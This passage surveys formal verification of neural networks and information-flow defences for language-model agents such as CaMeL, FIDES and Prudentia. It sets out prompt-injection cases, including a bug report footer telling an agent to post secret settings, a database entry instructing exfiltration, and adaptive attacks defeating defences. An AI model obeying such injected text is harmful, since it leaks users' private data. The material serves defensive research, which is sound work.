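The verifier may also contain bugs, as the wrong answers in the verification competition suggest. A counterexample is easy to check by running the model on it, but a claim that none exists needs more evidence.

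A proof-producing verifier supplies that evidence as a certificate, which a much simpler program, the proof checker, can confirm. For the small network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.2, the certificate would list two cases, x below 0.5 and x at least 0.5, with the inequalities that rule out y ≤ 0 in each. For example, when x is at least 0.5, ReLU(x − 0.5) = x − 0.5 and ReLU(x) ≥ x, so y ≥ 0.7.

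The checker confirms that the cases cover every x and that the sums are right, but it does not have to work out where to split. For larger networks, the certificate is a tree of cases that follows the verifier's search, with a list of multipliers for each final case. Multiplying the inequalities by these multipliers and adding them up produces the contradiction. According to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), the checker never divides, which keeps its arithmetic more stable. If a final case fails the check, the user gets a warning and can try to prove that case with another solver.

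The proof checker also needs scrutiny. The first checker for the verifier Marabou was written in C++ and used rounded arithmetic. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved the mathematics it relies on (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2024). *TorchLean* (2026) takes a similar approach with Lean, a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs). It treats outside verifiers as untrusted and checks the bounds they produce. However, a checked proof can still assume exact arithmetic, so proof checking does not solve the rounding problem.

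Another approach is to prove part of the verification tool correct in advance. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) does this for VeRAPAk, which divides the set of inputs into boxes and passes them to other verification tools. If VeRAPAk lost a box, it could report a property as proved without having checked part of the input set. The paper models the dividing step in Dafny, a language for verified programs, and proves that the smaller boxes stay inside the original box, do not overlap and have the same total volume as the original. The model has about 400 lines, roughly three-quarters of which support the proof, and Dafny checks it in just over two minutes.

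They also proved that the program eventually stops, because a computer can halve an interval only a finite number of times. This guarantee has limited practical use because the limit is so high. For a picture of 28 by 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1, the proof allows 149 halvings per pixel, or nearly 117,000 in a row, and each one doubles the number of boxes.

The proof assumes exact numbers and correct outside verifiers. It covers the Dafny model, but VeRAPAk is written in Python. To connect the model to the code, Davis and colleagues ran the Python code on 100,000 generated boxes and found no violations. Their test allowed small rounding differences, so it could miss a very narrow gap between boxes.

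### Whether AI makes checked proofs cheaper

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) called direct verification of a mature neural-network verifier "close to infeasible". Formal proofs have become much cheaper since then. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, 2026), an AI agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a system for reasoning about programs that do several things at once. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), agents proved every theorem in a collection of programming problems, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

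Nobody has to trust the AI for such proofs, because a small program checks every step. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) points out that its guarantees hold whatever the language model does. But people still have to check that the theorem is the right one. In *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), where an agent wrote some of the proofs, this was the main task left for human reviewers. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, likewise say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications.

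These projects verified ordinary software rather than a tool as complex as α,β-CROWN. In Murray's work, which comes closest, AI helped develop the formal proofs of the theory, but the certifier that applies the theory is still about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Verifying the certifier too looks affordable at a dollar per theorem, if someone can state what the code should do.

### Updates to the model

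A proof applies to one set of parameters. Retraining or compressing the model changes them and voids the proof, even if accuracy stays the same. Compression makes a model smaller or faster by removing parameters or storing them with fewer digits. Retraining is a particular problem for malware detectors, which need it frequently.

Incremental verification reuses work from the old proof. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, built a tool called IVAN that works as follows:

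1. It saves the tree of cases from the original proof.
2. It removes splits that did little to tighten the bounds.
3. It calculates new bounds for the updated network in each remaining final case.
4. It splits any case that the new bounds do not settle.

In the paper's small example, the original proof needed nine bound calculations, and so did a fresh proof for the updated network. Five of the nine were for final cases, so reusing the tree reduced the work to five calculations. Removing the unhelpful splits reduced it to three. The result is as trustworthy as a fresh proof because IVAN recalculates every final case and takes only the choice of splits from the old proof.

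On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verifying the updated network from scratch for networks that classify digits and small photographs, and 3.8 times as fast for the aircraft networks. The largest speedup was 43 times. The updated network must have the same structure as the old one, and large changes to its parameters make the tree from the old proof less useful. Compression may change the numerical precision, so the new proof should cover the compressed model's rounding.

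The tool in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) instead records and reuses combinations of ReLU signs that cannot occur. In the small network above, x − 0.5 cannot be positive while x is negative, and this remains true for any narrower range of x. The tool can therefore skip that combination when it checks a smaller perturbation set. Skipping such combinations made some tasks up to 1.9 times as fast. This works only while the network stays the same, so it helps to find the largest safe perturbation but not to renew a proof after retraining.

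Neither method prevents somebody from installing a new model with an old proof. A simple safeguard is to store a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file with the proof, and block the system from starting if the installed model file does not match the fingerprint.

### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

Many proofs begin after the input has passed through other software. For example, a camera picture may be resized before it reaches the classifier. Resizing that only averages neighbouring pixels cannot make the largest change bigger. But a common form of bicubic resizing, which keeps edges sharp, can give four neighbouring pixels in a row the weights −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. An attacker who changes each pixel in the most harmful direction can then change the result by up to 1.25 times as much, or 1.56 times if the weights are applied both across and down. In that case,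 a proof for changes of up to 4 steps in the resized picture would cover only 2 whole steps in the original. Including the resizing in the verified model fixes this, as does reducing the stated limit.

Other assumptions, such as a sensor's range or the usual delay between packets, can fail during operation. A run-time monitor is a small program that tests these assumptions on each input. It can check that every feature is in its valid range, the input meets the pre-condition of a proved property, and the sensors are working. When a check fails, the system should treat the model's answer as unproved and switch to a safe fallback. The monitor also shows how often the proofs apply. In tests by Flood and colleagues, the proofs about harmless traffic seldom applied.

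Local robustness is harder to monitor because the system receives only the altered picture, not the clean one. The system can instead try to certify the picture it receives. If no change of up to 4 steps alters the answer for that picture, and the clean picture is within 4 steps of it, both pictures must get the same answer. Murray's certifier takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, which is fast enough for many cameras. But a monitor can't determine from the picture alone whether the attacker kept to 4 steps. To check that, the defender needs context, such as a map that shows a stop sign at the crossing.

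### How far proof can reach

Some researchers want to extend proofs about a machine-learning model to cover its effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, and the world model can include uncertainty about how the world works.

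Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, whereas the threats that matter involve people, biology and machines too complex to model accurately. Even a good model would need detailed, current measurements of the world, which are hard to get. Dickson also doubts that more capable AI will solve these problems soon. If Dickson is right, a proof gives strong assurance about a rough model of the world, and people may mistake it for assurance about the world itself.

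Supporters such as Nora Ammann, who replied to critics in 2025, say the world model does not have to be complete. It can be deliberately pessimistic, like the models engineers already rely on for bridges and aircraft. It can also cover one narrow task instead of the whole world.

Both sides are partly right. Examples in this field suggest that proof is most promising where physics or the design of a system restricts what can happen, and weakest where the restriction is a guess about what an attacker will do. The limit on how sharply a car can turn between two video frames is a tiny world model that leaves out almost everything about driving but holds for every car with the stated steering angle and wheelbase. Nobody has a comparable limit on what an attacker might stick on a road sign.

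The British research agency ARIA is funding work on the idea through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began under Dalrymple. The original plan included specialised AI systems to help build world models and proofs. In late 2025, ARIA dropped that part and put more effort into the mathematical tools, because general-purpose AI was improving so quickly. The low cost of software proofs in 2026 supports that decision, but it does not answer Dickson's objection, since cheaper proofs do not make a world model more accurate.

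### What standards and law require

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) is an international standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It covers how to choose properties and methods and how to use them from design through operation. It does not set a required level of robustness, so an organisation that follows it still has to justify its own perturbation set.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples. The article does not require formal proof, though a proof could be part of the evidence of compliance. The article was due to apply to the high-risk uses the Act lists from August 2026, but the EU has postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated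 products, the EU has postponed the date to 2 August 2028.

Article 15 has a limited effect on the systems discussed here. According to the Act's recitals, components used only for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure, so a malware detector will often fall outside the high-risk category. Cars come under separate approval rules, and the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds to those rules.

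### Questions for an assessor

- Does the fingerprint of the running model match the one stored with the proof?
- What numerical precision, hardware and software does the system use, and does the proof allow for their rounding?
- Who trained the model, and could that person have wanted to mislead the verifier?
- Has an independent checker confirmed the proofs, and which programs does the result still depend on?
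- Does the proof start from the raw input or from the output of preprocessing?
- What share of recorded inputs, both harmless and malicious, meets the pre-conditions?
- What does the system do when a monitored assumption fails, and could an attacker cause that on purpose?

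## Defending language-model agents by the origin of their inputs

A language-model agent reads text, decides what to do and calls tools that send email, edit files or spend money. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows them. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports for a software project. An attacker files a report about a failed build. In a note at the end, the attacker claims that a maintainer has authorised the agent to read the project's secret settings and tells the agent to post them as a reply. A person would see an ordinary report with an odd footer, but the model receives one string of text with nothing to mark where the report ends and the attack begins.

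Language-model researchers use "context" to mean all the text a model reads before it answers, some of which an attacker may have written. The word can also mean facts about where that text came from, which are much harder to forge. For example, an attacker can claim in an email to be the user's manager, but the mail server can record that the email arrived from outside the company. Most of the evidence in this section is about origin labels, which use context in the second sense.

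### Defences that train or filter the model

Many defences leave it to the model to tell instructions from data. Spotlighting marks off outside text with special symbols, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested these and ten other defences, some of which were meant to stop users from obtaining harmful answers. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against spotlighting and sandwiching, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack told the model to complete a credential check before it carried out the user's request. Repeating the request did not help, because the malicious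 steps looked like part of it.

Training can do better, but not well enough to rely on. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained five models to treat a prompt with an injection as if the injection were absent. Their method gives the original model a clean prompt and gives the copy in training the same prompt with an injection. It then compares the two models' activations, the internal numbers they compute, at the last few positions before the answer begins. Training reduces

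loss = Σ ‖h(injected prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

Here h₀ is the original model's activations and h is the copy's. The sum runs over every layer and each of those positions. The next table shows how often attackers made the model begin its answer with "Hacked!", and the effect on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Fixed attacks, before → after | Adaptive attacks, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
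|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51% → 0.2% | 100% → 63% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% → 0.7% | 96% → 59% | 80% → 77% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 91% → 34% | 91% → 50% | 76% → 73% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% → 39% | 100% → 37% | 83% → 75% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 77% → 2% | 100% → 96% | 70% → 68% |

Part of the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks comes from how Shah and colleagues counted successes. They averaged the success rate over fixed attacks, but counted an adaptive attack as a success if any of eight attempts worked. Real attackers can also try repeatedly, though. If each injected email independently had a 1% chance of success, 100 emails would give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. The attacking model had only 1.5 billion parameters, fewer than any of its targets, so a stronger attacker might do better. The tests also covered only single answers, not agents with tools.

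### Labels and rules outside the model

A different approach assumes that an injection may fool the model and limits what can happen next. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent between two language models. The privileged model can call tools but never reads outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others published in 2025, develops this idea as follows:

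1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes a short program that carries out the request.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When a step involves making sense of outside text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as a value.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and the people who may read it.
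4. Before each tool call, a rule checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

The program is complete before the agent opens the email, so instructions in the email cannot add a step to it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets an agent plan one step at a time. FIDES hides untrusted results behind variable names, which the planning model can pass to tools without seeing the contents. The planning model may open a variable if it has to, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted. It can also query the quarantined model with the answer restricted to "yes" or "no". An attacker can then influence only a single bit, which a designer may decide is safe enough to act on.

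Both systems use information-flow control, an established security technique that carries labels from data to whatever a program derives from it. If a value z combines x and y, then z is untrusted if either x or y is, and

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* illustrates this with a user, Alex, who asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the sales figures, and Marco, who is not allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. A reply based on both emails may be read only by people allowed to read both, {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the label prevents the agent from sending it to Marco without approval, even though no attacker is involved.

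Two rules cover most tool calls in FIDES:

- *Trusted action*: the decision to call the tool, and the arguments that matter, must come from trusted data.
- *Permitted flow*: everyone who would receive the data must already have permission to read it.

### Tracing one request through the labels

Suppose Alex tells the agent to "send the report to the address in this email". Alex and Priya are allowed to read the report, and the email came from Marco.

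| Step | Value | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex gives the instruction | The request | Yes | Anyone |
| The agent fetches the report | The report | Yes | Alex and Priya |
| The agent fetches the email | The email's text | No | Alex and Marco |
| The quarantined model finds the address | The address | No | Alex and Marco |
| The agent tries to send the report | A call with the report and the address | The decision is trusted, but the address is not | The report's readers are still Alex and Priya |

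The call fails the trusted-action rule because an untrusted email supplied the recipient. For tools that send data out, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also allows calls that satisfy the permitted-flow rule. The agent therefore sends the report if the address is Priya's, but stops or asks Alex if it belongs to Marco or a stranger.

This blocks an attacker who put their own address in the email. It also blocks the legitimate case in which Alex wanted Marco to have the report, because the labels are the same in both. Alex can resolve this by checking the address and endorsing it, which relabels it as trusted, but endorsing it without checking removes the protection. If the email also contained an instruction to delete the report, CaMeL would ignore it, because Alex's request did not lead to a deletion step. But an attacker could still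 replace one permitted reader's address with another's.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check such a plan before any tool runs. Their example is similar: the plan finds Bob's email address in a message and writes to it. The rule is

AG(call_send_direct_msg → recipient_trusted)

AG means "at every point of every possible run". CaMeLoT turns the plan into a finite set of states, and a model checker (a program that examines every path through them) looks for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the privileged model can use it to revise the plan. This avoids running a long task that would fail at the last step. However, CaMeLoT's model lets a loop repeat any number of times, so it can reject safe plans. The permitted-flow rule can still be checked only when the program runs, because it depends on the actual recipient.

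### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Most tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging software. Using a fixed attack and the model GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an undefended agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none with the rules on. They had labelled as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks used. A company has to choose its labels without knowing the attacks, so its results could be worse.

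The rules also prevent some legitimate work. These are the shares of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Labels and rules, without hidden variables | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Hiding untrusted text helps because it keeps the rest of the run trusted. Many of the failed banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid. Other tasks failed because the model confused variable names. A better model, o1, raised the travel figure from 41% to 68%.

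In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. It completed 67% of the tasks with its rules off and 38% with them on, though these rates are uncertain by more than 20 percentage points either way because there are only 16 tasks. With the rules off, the attack succeeded in only one of 240 attacked runs, so the fixed plan stopped nearly all of these attacks by itself. The rules matter for attacks that alter a value inside a legitimate plan, such as the account number for a payment.

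The loss is smaller for the newest models but remains. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured it on teams of agents doing multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 22 percentage points across five models, and by 13 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These agents used the fixed plan without any rules about data, so the full defence would probably lower the completion rate further.

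Better models also resist the standard attacks without added defences. In a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that injections succeeded 36% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. But OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences, according to results cited in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026).

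CaMeL appears less useful when tested on new attack cases. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), these attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence, 7.5% with a filter called PromptArmor and 2.5% with CaMeL. But the agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and only 27.5% with CaMeL. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, so the test may have had only 40 cases, in which case CaMeL stopped just two more attacks than PromptArmor. The reason to prefer CaMeL is that its protection does not depend on recognising the attack.

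CaMeL also takes more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with CaMeL, the median AgentDojo task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defence. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's slowness to writing a program, rewriting it after errors and calling the quarantined model.

### Fewer approvals

Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons treat the undefended agent too generously. In practice, many products ask the user to approve every consequential action, and people who see too many requests stop reading them. An agent with labels has to ask only when a call breaks a rule. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a successor to FIDES that tells the planning model about the labels and rules so that it can avoid breaking them. With the model o3-mini on AgentDojo, the results were:

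| Agent | Approvals needed on completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 48 | 24% |
| Labels and rules, without hidden variables | 32 | 36% |
| FIDES | 19 | 50% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59% |

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of each action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten. But the user then has to judge the whole email, and if they miss a malicious line, Prudentia treats it as trusted.

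In a second test, agents browsed copies of Reddit and GitLab that contained injected posts. The attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15 to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. Prudentia resisted every attack, needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. But the only legitimate tasks were posting a comment and voting for a post, and neither required the planner to read untrusted text.

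### Gaps between agents and in the code

Labels protect an agent only if they stay attached to the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three CaMeL agents in which one searched a database, one sent messages, and an orchestrator instructed both. The user wanted the team to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address as well.

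The database agent and the orchestrator correctly treated the planted text as untrusted data. The orchestrator then put the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent, which treats whatever the orchestrator sends as a request from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model therefore accepted the attacker's words as trusted input and added the email to its plan, even though each agent had followed its own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, any such team with at least one untrusted data source has some request that allows this.

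Their solution, multi-CaMeL, separates every message between agents into instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In their tests, this lowered the average attack success rate from 0.2% to zero, but the share of tasks completed on the professional benchmark fell by about three percentage points.

Garby and colleagues found subtler leaks in CaMeL's own code. Suppose a program sets a flag to "rich" and changes it only if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that changes the flag never runs, so CaMeL never labels the flag as secret. The program can then send an email that depends on the flag, and the recipient learns that the balance is high. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop that its labels do not cover. Whether a rule blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and enough retries can reveal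 all of it.

### Deployments in 2026

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft uses the bug-report attack to show how FIDES works. The bug report is labeled "untrusted" and "public". If the model follows the injected instructions, the agent may still read the secret settings, but it then holds private data. The tool that posts comments accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the reply or asks a person. A separate rule stops the agent from changing files while it holds untrusted text.

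The release is experimental and has a risky default. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats the tool's output as trusted and public. Microsoft also describes experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, but it covers only some tools. GitHub's labels mark everything in a private repository as trusted, which is convenient but could fail if an employee pastes in a customer's message that contains an injection.

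Labels can also become too strict as an agent reads more sources. More of its data becomes untrusted and fewer people are allowed to see the result, until almost every action needs approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion" and suggests that documents signed by a known author could carry less restrictive labels. *Language-Based Agent Control* instead lets a model that has read untrusted text keep using tools, as long as each call satisfies the rules for data of that origin.

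### What exactly the proofs cover

These systems guarantee that untrusted data cannot trigger a forbidden action, whatever an attacker writes and however the model responds. This guarantee holds only if every label is correct, the rules forbid the right actions, and the enforcement code always applies those rules.

Garby and colleagues removed much of the doubt about the code by designing a small programming language for agents, called LLMbda, and proving its security in the proof assistant Lean. Their theorem is a form of non-interference. If two runs differ only in their secret data, an outsider sees the same outputs with the same probabilities, except that one run may fail to finish. The proof treats the language model as a source of random text with unknown probabilities, so it does not depend on the model behaving well. It covers the interpreter that actually runs the agent, but not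 the code that sends requests to the model over the network.

The Randori agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs across three models. Randori enforced only some of CaMeL's rules. It could also endorse untrusted values in its plan, but only before reading any real data. Without endorsement, the completion rate on another model fell from 75% to 62.5%. Endorsement weakens the protection against untrusted data, but the theorem shows that it cannot expose secrets.

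FIDES offers a weaker guarantee, explicit secrecy, which rules out copying secret data directly into a public channel. An observer may still learn something from which tools the agent uses. For example, if the agent creates a calendar entry only when a private email mentions a meeting, anyone who sees the entry learns that the email mentioned one.

The agent can also be wrong without breaking a rule. Costa and colleagues note that an instruction in an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent would then send. In one of their tests, the user asked the agent to change a bank password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent changed the password because one payment was large, without reading the payment's description. The reasoning was poor, but the rules allowed the change because the amount was trusted data.

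### Proofs about the language model itself

Direct proofs about language models are much less advanced than proofs about the code around them. The winning tool in the 2026 verification competition could only partly handle small transformers, and GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models that Shah and colleagues trained, is more than 250,000 times their size.

Language models are hard to verify for reasons besides their size. Local robustness suits images because a small change in brightness rarely changes what they show, but one added word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If an attacker can insert 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible insertions. The right response also depends on what the user meant, which nobody has expressed as a formula.

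Methods that only query a model can certify narrower claims. In 2023 Aounon Kumar, Chirag Agarwal and others proposed erase-and-check for filters that detect harmful requests. If an attacker can add up to 20 tokens to the end of a request to disguise it, the method runs the filter on the full text and on 20 shortened versions, each with one more token removed from the end. It rejects the request if the filter flags any of the 21 texts as harmful. One of them must be the original request, so if the filter recognises that request as harmful, the method also rejects the disguised version. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the method certified the detection of 92% of harmful requests.

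This certificate does not cover an attacker who rewords the request. It is also a poor fit for prompt injection, because a filter that sees only the words cannot tell whether "send the report to this address" came from the user, in which case it is harmless, or from an attacker. Ghitu and Wicker showed that votes among separately trained models can certify an agent's choice of tool, but only against poisoned training data, not against instructions in an email.
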